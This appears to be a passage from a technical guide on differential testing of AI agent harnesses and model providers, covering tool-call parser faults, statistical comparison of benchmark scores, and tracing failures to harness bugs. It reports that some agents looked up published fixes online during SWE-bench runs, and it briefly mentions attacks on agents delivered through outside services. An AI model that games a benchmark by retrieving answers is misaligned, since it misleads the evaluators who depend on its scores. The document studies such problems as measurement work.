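| Parsed call | Write auth.ts with half its contents | None, because the reply is incomplete | None, because the parser treats the reply as ordinary text |
| Executed command | Overwrites auth.ts with half a file | None | None |
| Next request | Contains "File written" | Contains an error about the length limit | None |
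| End reason | None yet | None yet | Completed |

Only Harness B handles the reply safely. Comparing only the executed commands would show no difference between B and C, and comparing only the end reasons would show no difference between A and B. Comparing all four items distinguishes the three harnesses and shows where each fault begins. In A, the parser repaired a call that it should have rejected. In C, the parser lost the call, and the harness then wrongly treated the fragment as a final answer.

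### Comparing providers of Kimi K2

Moonshot AI has used differential testing on the serving layer. Many companies run its Kimi K2 models on their own servers, and users had reported that tool calls worked better on some services than on others. Moonshot's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends the same 4,000 requests to each service and compares the responses with those from Moonshot's official API. The test uses the real model rather than a scripted replay, so some responses differ by chance.

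The main measure is whether a service calls a tool on the same requests as the official API. A true positive (TP) is a request on which both call a tool. On a false positive (FP), only the tested service does, and on a false negative (FN), only the official API does. Then

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The other measure, schema accuracy, is the share of the service's tool calls whose arguments fit the tool's schema:

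schema accuracy = valid calls / all calls triggered

For example, vLLM eventually triggered 1,325 tool calls with the model Kimi K2-0905. vLLM's published precision of 82.0% and recall of 85.2% imply that 1,086 of these calls were on requests where the official API also called a tool, with 239 false positives and 188 false negatives. The F1 was 83.6%. Schema accuracy was 76.0%, because 1,007 of all the calls vLLM triggered were valid.

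An F1 of 83.6% is about as high as a correct service is likely to score. When Moonshot ran its own API several times, the F1 averaged 84% for this model and 76% for Kimi K2 Thinking, because the models' choices are partly random. Moonshot therefore accepts scores above 80% and 73% respectively. The measure can identify a badly broken service but would probably miss a fault that affects one call in two hundred. It also doesn't check which tool the model chose or what arguments it supplied.

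These are some of the results for Kimi K2-0905 from Moonshot's tests of 15 November 2025:

| Service | F1 | Calls triggered | Valid calls | Schema accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | Reference | 1,274 | 1,274 | 100% |
| DeepInfra | At least 80% | 1,365 | 1,365 | 100% |
| vLLM | At least 80% | 1,325 | 1,007 | 76.0% |
| Together | At least 80% | 1,266 | 911 | 72.0% |
| Groq | 69.5% | 1,042 | 1,042 | 100% |
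| Nebius | 50.6% | 644 | 544 | 84.5% |

The two measures detect different problems. Groq's calls were all valid, but it often differed from the official API in when it called a tool. Together matched the official API about as often as could be expected, but more than a quarter of its calls were invalid. An agent running on either service could fail tasks that it would have solved on Moonshot's own API.

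Of the 14 services tested besides Moonshot's, 12 reached the F1 threshold, but six of those 12 had a schema accuracy between 72% and 76%. Results for Kimi K2 Thinking were better, with schema accuracy between 83% and 100%. Two of 13 services missed the F1 threshold for that model. One of them, Chutes, called a tool on 3,657 of the 4,000 requests, almost twice as often as the official API.

### Three faults between Kimi K2 and vLLM

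vLLM's result had been far worse before an engineer investigated it. In the test of version 0.11.0 described earlier, the model had simply written text on most of the requests that should have led to a tool call.

vLLM normally builds the prompt with the model's chat template, a small program supplied with the model. The engineer first ran the template outside vLLM and sent the finished prompt to a simpler interface. Most of the failures disappeared, so the fault had to lie in how vLLM used the template.

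The template had an option to end the prompt with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. Kimi's code accepted this option through a catch-all parameter instead of naming it. For security reasons, vLLM passes on only the options that a template's code names, so it silently dropped this one. Without the marker, the model often continued the conversation as plain text instead of answering. Moonshot fixed this by naming the option in the model's files.

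Another fault appeared when an earlier message contained a tool call but no text. vLLM converted the empty text into a list containing one empty item. Kimi's template expected plain text, so it printed the list, including its brackets, into the prompt, which confused the model. Moonshot changed the template to handle both forms.

The last fault was in the parser. Kimi K2 is supposed to give each call an identifier such as `functions.search:2`, but it sometimes wrote `search:2`, often because earlier calls in the conversation had identifiers in the shorter form. vLLM's parser split the identifier at the full stop, so when there was none, it raised an exception and discarded an otherwise valid call. Moonshot's official API avoids the problem by renaming old identifiers before the model sees them. Moonshot recommended that other services do the same, and the engineer proposed a more tolerant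 parser.

| | Official API | vLLM before | vLLM after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls triggered | 1,286 | 248 | 1,325 |
| Valid calls | 1,286 | 218 | 1,007 |
| Invalid calls | 0 | 30 | 318 |
| Schema accuracy | 100% | 87.9% | 76.0% |

Valid calls rose more than fourfold after the repairs. (The text of vLLM's account gives 971 valid calls, but its table and Moonshot's both give 1,007.) Schema accuracy fell, however, because it covers only the calls that a service triggers, and vLLM now triggered many more. An engineer who watched only schema accuracy would have concluded that the repairs had made the service worse.

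Many of the remaining errors were calls to tools that the current request did not offer, such as an image generator mentioned earlier in the conversation. The model was capable of this mistake on either service, but the official API prevents it with constrained decoding, which vLLM did not yet apply to Kimi's tool calls.

Moonshot AI later replaced the verifier with a broader one. The company had traced many reports of odd benchmark scores to wrong sampling settings, so the new verifier first checks that a service enforces the correct ones. It also includes a mathematics test with very long answers, which can expose memory faults and loss of numerical precision that short tests miss. The full set of tests takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each.

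Comparing two versions of the same serving software can show whether repairs worked. NVIDIA's *Tool Calling Probe Snapshot for Dynamo 1.2* (2026) compares the released and development versions of Dynamo, the company's serving software. With Kimi K2.6, 22 of 36 test requests failed on the released version and two failed on the development version. NVIDIA attributed 18 of the 22 failures to the parser or API and three to timeouts. Both failures on the development version occurred because the model asked for clarification instead of starting a task.

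### Provider errors that look like wrong answers

Serving faults also affect benchmarks that use no tools. In December 2025, the research group Epoch AI tested several open models on different providers' services using GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. It ran the benchmark four times on each service, retried failed requests up to three times, and scored any request that still failed as a wrong answer.

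Scores differed between providers for every model tested. Some providers returned empty replies or stopped before reaching the length limit. Others had a lower length limit than they advertised. Several rejected requests because they had received too many, particularly for GLM-4.6, a recent model at the time. None of these failures reflects the model's knowledge of science, but each lowered its score. Epoch AI doesn't normally score errors this way in its published results, but did so here to measure the providers.

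OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS lets users choose low, medium or high reasoning effort. When requests went through the intermediary OpenRouter to Amazon Bedrock, the setting did not arrive correctly, and the model performed equally well at all three levels. Every request still succeeded, so anyone who tested only the high setting would have seen a plausible but misleading score.

Small score gaps between providers may be due to chance. When Epoch AI varied only the prompt and the sampling temperature for GPT-OSS, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and the differences were not statistically significant.

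A model's score can depend on the API format even when the provider is the same. Epoch AI cites a 23-percentage-point gap that the AI company MiniMax reported between its own API format and Chat Completions, a format that OpenAI introduced and many services accept. MiniMax (2025) reports scores of 87 and 64 on τ²-bench for its model M2, but describes the comparison as between keeping and discarding the model's earlier reasoning. M2 reasons between tool calls and relies on later requests including that reasoning. Standard Chat Completions has no field for returning it.

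The gap therefore comes from losing the reasoning rather than from the format itself. MiniMax notes that many programs also discard the reasoning when they use Anthropic's format, which has a field for it, and MiniMax's version of the OpenAI format adds a field that preserves it. Discarding the reasoning lowered the score by 12.6 points on BrowseComp, a test of web research, but by only 2.2 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding tasks. A scripted replay could expose the fault without running any benchmark, because the reasoning would be missing from the next request.

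### When implementations share a fault

Differential testing can't detect a fault that makes every implementation give the same wrong result. Such faults would be rare if separately written programs failed independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system, without discussing the work with each other. Knight and Leveson ran every program on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a separate, heavily tested program.

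The programs were very reliable, and six never failed. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, when independent failures at their individual rates would have produced only about 126 such inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. For example, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, more than one programmer remembered that the angle between them could be zero but forgot that it could be 180 degrees.

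AI coding agents make shared mistakes too. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by agents in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Some programs written by different agents or in different languages shared faults. Many of the shared failures involved difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification, although Knight and Leveson had not blamed the specification for theirs.

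Comparison can still be useful despite these results, because programs that fail on the same input may give different wrong answers, which a comparison would catch. When Ron and colleagues took the majority answer from every possible group of three programs, average failures fell from 387 to 131 per million inputs, and 68% of the groups never failed.

Harnesses probably have more opportunities to share faults than those programs did, because they often use the same libraries and services. For example, every harness that sent requests through LiteLLM would have been exposed to its fault with the "$ref" field. The six Kimi services with a schema accuracy of 72% to 76% may also have shared a cause of failure, such as missing constrained decoding, though Moonshot's results don't establish this. An engineer who compared only those six could have mistaken the invalid calls for the model's normal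 behaviour, because the services had similar results.

NVIDIA's tests found that, with three models, Dynamo failed to preserve text inside a tool call's arguments if the text resembled the markers around a call. It failed whether it streamed the reply in pieces or returned it whole, so comparing the two modes might have found no difference. NVIDIA noticed the fault because the test specified the text that should arrive. An invariant can likewise catch a shared fault, because it does not depend on a second implementation being right.

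### When the reference is wrong

A difference between two programs' results doesn't show which one is at fault. Most of the bugs McKeeman found were in the compilers used for comparison, not in DIGITAL's own. McKeeman suggested ranking compilers by how often they disagreed with the majority, but allowed that the developers of an outvoted compiler might "prove the majority wrong". In the auth.ts example, if there had been two more harnesses like A, overwriting the file would have been the majority behaviour.

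An official service is a better reference than a majority vote, but it may do more than run the model. Moonshot's API renamed old identifiers and constrained the model's output, so the input the model received and the outputs it could produce differed slightly from those under vLLM. The resulting gap matters to a user choosing a service, but a researcher can't attribute the official result to the model alone because it also reflects Moonshot's safeguards.

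The stored test data can contain errors too. EvalScope, a program for running evaluations, includes a version of Moonshot's test with 2,000 of the requests. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, some of these requests contain earlier tool calls with malformed JSON, which EvalScope repairs when it loads them. A service tested through EvalScope therefore receives slightly different input on those requests from the input used to produce the stored official answers.

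### When harnesses differ on purpose

Harnesses also differ because their developers made different choices, and these differences can easily outnumber those caused by bugs. *Same Signal, Different Semantics* (2026) compared the behaviour of coding agents across harnesses and models. In 44 of 63 comparisons, the harness explained more of the variation than the model did. An engineer who compared complete runs from two harnesses would therefore find differences almost everywhere.

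*AgentProv* (2026) examines tests for whether a provider has secretly replaced an advertised model with another. Tests that compare the text of replies can wrongly flag honest providers, because each provider adds its own instructions to the prompt. *AgentProv* instead compares how often the model chooses each tool, since small changes to the prompt rarely affect that choice.

For harnesses, the engineer can list the permitted differences before the test, much as the C standard does for compilers. As with invariants, the list should allow design choices, such as a harness's own output limit, but not false reports, such as success after a failed command. If a difference is neither clearly permitted nor clearly a fault, the harness's documentation may resolve the question. Otherwise, the harness's developers have to decide.

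Joshi compares a harness with its own earlier version, which is the easiest comparison because the developers know what they meant to change. Comparisons with other harnesses are harder to interpret, but they can expose faults that both versions share. McKeeman warns that developers with many unfixed bugs do not welcome a program that keeps finding more, and that random tests find the same bug repeatedly until someone fixes it. Grouping failures by the first point of difference would give a harness's developers fewer reports to read.

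## Comparing whole harnesses by their benchmark scores

A scripted replay can show that two harnesses treat the same reply differently, but not whether the difference affects the performance of a real model, which may recover from an error or never trigger it. The most direct test is to run one model in several harnesses on the same benchmark and compare the scores. Several groups have done this, and their results seem at first to conflict.

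### Large gaps, small gaps and no gap

Epoch AI reports that changing the harness moved GPT-5's score on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. It gives no error margins for these figures.

Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found smaller gaps between harnesses. They ran two models in three open-source harnesses (Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands) on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, an extended version of Terminal-Bench, with one run per combination. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 48% of the tasks in Goose and 50% in each of the others. MiniMax M2.5 solved 38% in Goose and 46% in each of the others, but the 95% interval for that 8-point gap ran from zero to 18 points. A separate breakdown in the paper counts one or two fewer solved tasks for four of the six model-harness combinations, which lowers each of those scores by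 two to four percentage points.

Token use differed far more. With Qwen, OpenCode used about 1.15 million tokens per solved task, about 40 times as many as Goose, which used about 28,000. The two took similar numbers of turns, so most of the difference came from tokens used per turn, though the harnesses also count tokens differently.

In the widest comparison, *Harness-Bench*, Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran ten models in seven harnesses on 274 office, data and software tasks, once each, and gave partial credit for unfinished work. For nine of the models, scores in the best and worst harnesses were 5.0 to 9.5 points apart. For Qwen3.8-27B the gap was 39.2 points, from 65.1 in OpenCode to 25.9 in Goose. The size of the gap also depends on the measure. GLM-5.3's average score was less than two points higher in OpenCode than in Codex, but its share of tasks with full credit in the same runs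 was 13.5 percentage points higher.

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) reports no statistically significant difference in time horizon between either harness and METR's own. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes about half the time. METR compared Claude Code with a simple harness of its own, using Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex with another, using GPT-5. When METR repeatedly resampled the data, Claude Code beat METR's harness in 50.7% of samples, and Codex did so in 14.5%.

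### Testing a gap task by task

Both harnesses attempt the same tasks, so it is better to compare them task by task than to compare two percentages. Tasks that the model solves in both harnesses, or in neither, don't show which harness is better. McNemar's test therefore uses only the remaining tasks. If *b* is the number solved only in harness A and *c* the number solved only in harness B, the test statistic is

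χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

If the harnesses were equally good, each of these tasks would be equally likely to favor either harness. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the observed one. The table shows three invented results on 500 tasks.

| Solved only in A | Solved only in B | Score gap | χ² | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 | 2 points | 2.0 | 0.16 |
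| 60 | 20 | 8 points | 20.0 | Below 0.00001 |
| 12 | 2 | 2 points | 7.1 | 0.008 |

Equally good harnesses would produce a split like the one in the first row about one time in six, so it is weak evidence of a difference. The second row is very strong evidence. The third has the same 2-point gap as the first but is more convincing because the harnesses disagreed on so few tasks. For small counts, calculating the coin-toss probabilities exactly is safer, and gives 0.20 for the first row and 0.013 for the third.

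Ignoring the pairing loses information. If the scores in the first row were 66% and 64%, a test that treated them as separate samples would give a p-value of about 0.51.

In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) report that, of 391 tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 11 only in Claude Code and 3 only in mini-SWE-agent, a gap of 2.0 points with an exact p-value of 0.057. But they compared three pairs of harnesses, which made it more likely that at least one pair would show a low p-value by chance. After correction for this, the p-value was 0.17.

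McNemar's test also assumes that the tasks are independent. A slow model server can affect every task in a run at once, and the resulting failures would then count against whichever harness was running.

### How much a rerun changes

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured chance variation directly by running twelve set-ups ten times each on SWE-bench Verified. The set-ups combined three models, two harnesses and two sampling temperatures. The gap between a set-up's best and worst runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points.

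The variation persisted at a temperature of zero, which should make a model always pick its most likely next token. In one task from the Django project, two zero-temperature runs began with the same 93 tokens and then phrased a sentence differently. One run then searched a single file, put its change in the wrong place and failed, while the other searched a whole folder and succeeded.

These figures indicate how many runs a comparison needs. If the standard deviation between runs is σ and the true gap is δ, then detecting the gap four times in five at the usual 5% significance level takes about

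n = 15.7 σ² / δ²

runs of each harness. With the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, a 2-point gap needs 9 runs of each and a 1-point gap needs 36.

Chance also widens the gap between the best and worst scores when many harnesses are compared. If seven identical harnesses were each run once, with the same standard deviation, the best and worst would differ by about four points on average, so some of the gaps in Harness-Bench are probably noise. Yao and colleagues did not repeat their runs, but they chose the best harness for each model on some tasks and tested those choices on the rest. Compared with using one harness for every model, this changed average scores by at most 0.14 points, so most of the apparent advantages in average score did not carry over to the other tasks. The share of tasks with full credit rose by 2.5 to 2.7 points, which suggests that some differences are real.

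Repeated runs can also confirm a large effect. In the experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, the coding model Devstral-2 averaged 63.5% over ten runs in a minimal harness and 34.9% over ten in the R2E-Gym harness. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap of nearly 29 points. A second model, trained in R2E-Gym, scored 3 points higher there than in the minimal harness. Devstral-2's low score could come from a bug in R2E-Gym or from tools that don't suit the model, and the scores alone don't distinguish the two.

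### Changing the harness compared with running it again

Liu and Han combined the two kinds of experiment. They ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on the 45 hardest usable tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and four of the models on 447 other tasks. They also reran every model in at least one harness without changing anything. The table shows how many of the hard tasks four of the models solved in each run.

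| Model | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37 | 38 | 36, 37, 36 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21, 20 | 27, 27 | 24, 23 |
| HY4-Preview | 26, 24 | 21, 24 | 23, 24 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 20, 18 | 18, 18 | 22, 19 |

After the first run, HY4-Preview seemed to do 11 points better in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenCode, but in the second run it solved 24 tasks in every harness. Across all the models, rerunning the hard tasks changed the outcome of 13% of them at the median, and changing the harness also changed 13%. Changing the model changed the outcome of 26%.

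A single run can mislead even on a larger set of tasks. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the other 447 tasks, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode were 0.2 points apart in the first run and 3.4 points apart in the second, a statistically significant gap even after correction (p = 0.024). Across both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and not significant.

Equal rates of changed outcomes do not prove that the harnesses perform equally well. Suppose a model solves a task with probability *p* in harness A and *q* in harness B. A rerun changes the outcome with probability 2p(1 − p) in A and 2q(1 − q) in B, while a change of harness does so with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Subtracting the average of the two rerun rates from the last figure leaves

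(p − q)²

If a fault in B lowered the chance of success on every task from 0.7 to 0.6, the score would fall by ten points, but switching from A to B would change only one more outcome per 100 tasks than a rerun would. If B instead always failed on a tenth of the tasks, all of which the model always solved in A, the score would also fall by ten points, but ten more outcomes per 100 would change than in a rerun. The comparison therefore reveals faults that ruin the same tasks every time but can easily miss faults that slightly lower the odds on every task.

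Liu and Han's result suggests that few tasks were reliably solvable in one harness and reliably unsolvable in another. A direct check on the two Qwen models also suggests this. In 12 cases, exactly one of two harnesses solved a hard task in each of the two runs. The same harness succeeded both times in 5 of these cases, and the successful harness changed between runs in the other 7.

The clearest exception was Qwen3.8-27B on the 447 tasks, where OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points. OpenCode does not prompt the model to continue when a reply reaches the output limit. The last reply was cut off this way in 34 runs, 33 of which failed. Replies reached Claude Code's limit in 52 runs, but it prompted the model to continue, and only one of those runs ended on a cut-off reply. When Liu and Han raised OpenCode's limit on the affected tasks, successes rose from 86 to 99 out of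 146 attempts (p = 0.076). The cut-off replies are therefore a likely but unproven cause of OpenCode's deficit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points, so neither result supports a general ranking of the harnesses.

Comparisons of this size mostly can't detect small effects. At the rate of disagreement Liu and Han observed, running each harness once on 447 tasks would detect a 5-point difference 80% of the time. With 45 tasks, no difference of any size would be detected that often. Detecting a 2-point difference that often would take roughly 2,700 tasks.

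### Memory, time limits and network access

A score can also change when the model and harness stay the same. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes running Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings. The strictest guaranteed each container the benchmark's recommended memory and processing power, but killed the container as soon as it exceeded them. The loosest had no limit. The success rate was 6 points higher with no limit than under the strictest setting (p < 0.01), and the share of tasks lost to infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 0.5%.

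Most of the gain came from approaches that the extra memory made possible, not from preventing container crashes. Raising the limit to three times the recommended resources cut infrastructure errors to 2.1% without detectably raising the score, because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Raising it further cut errors by only another 1.6 points but increased success by almost 4. One such approach, which some models take on a statistical task, is to begin by installing large data-analysis libraries. This exhausts the memory under a strict limit, while other models avoid the problem by writing the mathematics from scratch.

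The effect of a harness fault could also depend on the server's memory limit. A harness that leaves timed-out commands running uses more memory than one that stops them, which might make a run fail on a server with a low limit but not on one with a higher limit.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised scores by 1.54 points. Anthropic recommends being sceptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the set-ups are known to match. It has also noticed that pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because model servers are busier at some hours, but has not measured this.

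Benchmark developers have begun to act on such findings. Terminal-Bench (2026) reports that some of the largest gains from the repairs in version 2.1 came on tasks that had been failing because of unsuitable resource limits. For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench adopted Anthropic's method of running tasks with ample resources and then choosing limits that don't affect the results. Every task now has an eight-hour time limit, which the leading models rarely or never reach.

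Network access can matter even more than memory. In early runs by Liu and Han, agents using DeepSeek and Qwen models looked up the published fix in 312 of 439 attempts. Of the scored attempts that did so, 96% passed, compared with 71% of those that never used the network. Claude models looked up the fix in only 4 of 445 attempts. Liu and Han discarded all these scores and cut off the agents' internet access.

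### Why a score gap is a weak sign of a fault

Even when a score gap between harnesses persists across repeated runs on identical servers, it reflects differences in prompts, tools and budgets as well as bugs. Vats and Golev limited Goose and OpenHands to 40 turns but could not set a limit for OpenCode. Bölük's experiment showed that an edit tool can change a score by tens of points without containing a bug. Scores also depend on how the harness is connected to the benchmark. Liu and Han cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one. HAL's Generalist likewise lost points because many of its episodes never reached the grader.

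The run records in Harness-Bench show how different the causes can be. In Goose, Qwen3.8-27B made 69 calls to tools that did not exist there, 68 of them for a file-reading tool. Goose is designed for models to read text files through the shell, which other models managed, so this was a poor fit between model and harness. Nanobot, however, appears to have a bug. In 38 of 237 inspected runs with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, its compaction step replaced tool results with notices before the results reached the model. Nanobot had the lowest average score of the seven harnesses with that model, 60.9, but it also had the lowest average with five other models. Readers cannot tell from the ranking that tool results were lost or how much the loss lowered the score.

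A broken tool may barely affect the score. OpenCode downloads its search program the first time it needs it, so its search tools failed in Liu and Han's offline tests until Liu and Han preinstalled the program. On the larger task set, OpenCode without the program scored about 2 points lower with one Qwen model and about 2 points higher with the other. Differences that small could be due to chance, and losing the search tools is unlikely to have helped the model that scored higher. Someone looking only at the scores would have had no reason to suspect that the search tools were broken.

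Equal scores don't rule out harness faults either. If one harness loses 5% of tasks because it cuts off long outputs, and another loses a different 5% because it mishandles timeouts, their scores will match. As in differential testing, a fault that both share produces no difference. In Vats and Golev's tests, Qwen solved exactly half the tasks in both OpenCode and OpenHands, but the failures had little in common. OpenHands submitted six plausible but wrong solutions and ran out of turns six times, while OpenCode did neither.

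Token use sometimes reveals a problem that the score hides. For example, truncated output made Sehgal and colleagues' agent use more tokens without making it less accurate. But high token use doesn't always mean that the harness is faulty. With one model, Liu and Han estimate that Claude Code's instructions and tool definitions added about 16,600 tokens to every request, compared with about 800 for mini-SWE-agent. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing 41% to 46% of a model's reasoning during its runs largely preserved its performance, so a large share of an agent's tokens may be unnecessary even when the harness works correctly.

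Comparing whole harnesses is more useful for choosing which runs to inspect. METR looked for tasks on which Claude Code or Codex did much worse than METR's own harnesses, then read the transcripts. In some cases, the scoring code had rejected correct answers because they contained newlines or spaces, and METR rescored them.

Repeated runs make such a list much shorter. If a model has an even chance of solving a task in either harness, single runs will give different results half the time. With three runs in each harness, the chance that the model succeeds every time in one and fails every time in the other is one in 32.

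## Tracing a low score back to a fault

A fuzzer can show that a harness mishandles an input, but not that the input ever occurred in a benchmark run. To find out whether the fault lowered a score, an engineer has to identify the runs it affected and measure how often the model solves those tasks after the fault is fixed.

### From a finding to two scores

Suppose a fuzzer finds that a harness sometimes returns an empty result for a long directory listing. The engineer could proceed in six steps:

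1. Minimise the input. If a single byte, the first half of an é, still produces the empty result, the cause is a decoding error that the harness hides.
2. Search the stored trajectories for the fault's signature, meaning the pattern it leaves in the record. Here that is an empty result from a command that should have printed something.
3. Count the affected runs, including those that passed.
4. Fix this fault and change nothing else.
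5. Rerun the affected tasks, and a control sample of unaffected ones, in both the old and the fixed harness.
6. Report the scores with and without the fault, along with the number of affected runs.

The search can be difficult because an empty result may be correct and the trajectory usually doesn't show what the tool printed. To check, the engineer can repeat the suspicious commands in a fresh container and log any decoding errors. If the evaluation saved the tools' raw output, the engineer can instead replay each recorded run through the old and the fixed code. The fault cannot have affected a run that produces identical messages with both versions.

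The old harness needs a rerun too, because things other than the harness can change between runs. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports that the provider Together AI began serving a newer version of DeepSeek R1 under the existing name on the day the newer version was released. OpenRouter could by default serve the same model at different numerical precisions from one call to the next. If the engineer compared the fixed harness's score with last month's score, such changes would look like effects of the fix.

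In a hypothetical evaluation, a model solved 300 of 500 tasks, or 60%, and the fault occurred in 80 runs, 60 of which failed. Even before any rerun, an evaluator can tell that the fault lowered the score by at most 12 percentage points, because the score would be 72% if all 60 failed runs had succeeded.

| Tasks | Solved in original run | Solved in rerun, old harness | Solved in rerun, fixed harness |
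|---|---|---|---|
| 60 affected tasks that failed | 0 | 9 | 18 |
| 20 affected tasks that passed | 20 | 11 | 14 |
| All 80 affected tasks | 20 | 20 | 32 |
| 100 unaffected tasks | 67 | 66 | 67 |

With the fixed harness's results for all 80 affected tasks, the model solves 312 tasks, or 62.4%, so the fault lowered its score by about 2.4 points. Results on the unaffected tasks barely changed, so there is no sign that the fix had side effects. A real comparison would need several reruns of each task and a paired test to rule out chance.

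### Why rerunning only the failures misleads

Rerunning only the 60 failures can save money, but it inflates the score because it counts tasks that pass by luck on a second attempt and misses earlier passes that would fail on one. In the example, it would add 18 solved tasks and give a score of 63.6%. But the old harness also solved 9 of those tasks on a second attempt, and 6 of the 20 earlier passes failed on the rerun even with the fix.

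The bias can be large. Suppose a fix does nothing, and the model solves each task with probability *p* in either harness. If the engineer keeps every pass and reruns every failure once, the expected score is

p + (1 − p)p

The useless fix appears to add p(1 − p), which is 25 points when *p* is 0.5. In Liu and Han's experiment, described earlier, rerunning hard tasks changed a median of 13% of outcomes. About half of those changes should be from failure to success, so a useless fix would appear to raise the score on those tasks by six or seven points.

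In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) remove this bias with what they call a paired placebo. They restore a failed run to the moment before a chosen step, substitute a different action and let the same agent continue five times. They then repeat this with the agent's original action and subtract its success rate from the substitute's. They cite another team's unguided reruns, which repaired 6.90% of failures. Canale and Soulis selected failures that recurred, but reruns with the original action still succeeded 3.5% of the time.

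### A fault in a failed run may be harmless

Finding a fault in a failed run does not show that the fault caused the failure, because the model might have failed anyway. Kapoor and colleagues' results show how often solved runs contain faults too. They used Docent, which searches transcripts for a described behaviour with a language model, on 1,634 runs from AssistantBench (web research), SciCode (scientific programming) and CORE-Bench (reproducing published results). "Tool failure" below includes the model's own mistakes with tools, while a "barrier" is an obstacle in the harness or environment, such as a crashed browser or a missing package.

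| Benchmark | Tool failure, failed runs | Tool failure, solved runs | Barrier, failed runs | Barrier, solved runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 32% | 25% | 56% | 2% |
| SciCode | 98% | 100% | 44% | 28% |
| CORE-Bench | 90% | 84% | 40% | 11% |

(For SciCode, "solved" means passing at least one part of a task, and for AssistantBench it means any score above zero.)

Tool failures were almost as common in solved runs as in failed ones, so finding one in a failed run does little to explain the failure. Barriers look more harmful, but the most striking gap is partly due to how they were labeled. On AssistantBench, the label applied only to runs that ended without a final answer, and such runs could hardly succeed.

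Even a real difference can be misleading, because failing runs are often longer and so have more chances to contain a fault. If a harmless fault affects one call in two hundred, it will appear in about 26% of runs with 60 calls and 45% of runs with 120.

Another mistake is to count how often something appears among failures without checking how common it is overall. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) gives an example from a set of attacks on agents. Responses from outside services carried 84.9% of the successful attacks, but they also carried the attack in 84.6% of the tasks, so the first figure doesn't show that services are the weak point.

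### Replaying from the step where the fault occurred

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that to establish causes, they would have had to restore each run at the point of failure, correct the error and continue the run, which they did not have the resources to do. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that nobody should attribute a failure to something in a run's history without such an experiment or a method that such experiments have validated.

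A version that takes less compute tests a single decision. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a system for improving how harnesses manage context. The system avoids full reruns because later steps may diverge for unrelated reasons. It edits the context at one point and has the model choose its next action again. For the directory listing, the engineer would replace the empty result with the real file names. If the model gave up in the original run but now opens the right file, the fault changed its decision. Whether it also changed the outcome depends on the rest of the run.

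A restored run can differ from the original if the snapshot omits part of the run's state. Pakhomov and Nijkamp took snapshots of 24 states in a benchmark whose simulated tools fail at random, using a fixed script in place of a model. Copies restored from the same snapshot always agreed with each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 states when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had omitted the random number generator's position in its sequence, and saving it removed every difference. The final grades never differed, so comparing only grades would have missed the problem. An engineer should therefore compare a restored run with the original, step by step, before using it to test a fix.

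### What searches of transcripts have found

Kapoor and colleagues checked their automated labels by reading 116 flagged runs. The flags were correct in 87% of 49 runs for one label, 94% of 36 for another and 100% of 31 for a third. None of these was the tool-failure or barrier label, and the researchers could not tell from flagged runs how many cases the search had missed.

The search also found a serious fault in an agent supplied with TAU-bench. The agent's prompt included worked examples, some of which came from the benchmark's own test tasks. The team had already spent about $1,000 on runs with this agent, and it discarded all the results. The fault would have raised scores, and no one could have detected it from the scores alone.

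*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) describes a search for faults that lower scores in TAU-bench's 50 airline tasks. The researchers used runs from 13 models and began with tasks that almost no model solved or that stronger models failed more often than weaker ones. Two AI judges then assessed whether failed runs deserved to pass, and the researchers checked each task by hand. They found errors in 25 tasks. Nine had reference answers that contradicted the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors.

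When they excluded these tasks, the average share of tasks that a model solved in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. They conclude that the benchmark had understated the models' ability by about half. The two averages imply a success rate of only 1.6% on the excluded tasks, so faulty tasks did hold scores down. But the search had started from tasks with low success rates, and removing such tasks raises the average even if some of them were hard rather than faulty. Someone would have to repair the excluded tasks and rerun them to learn how many the models could solve.

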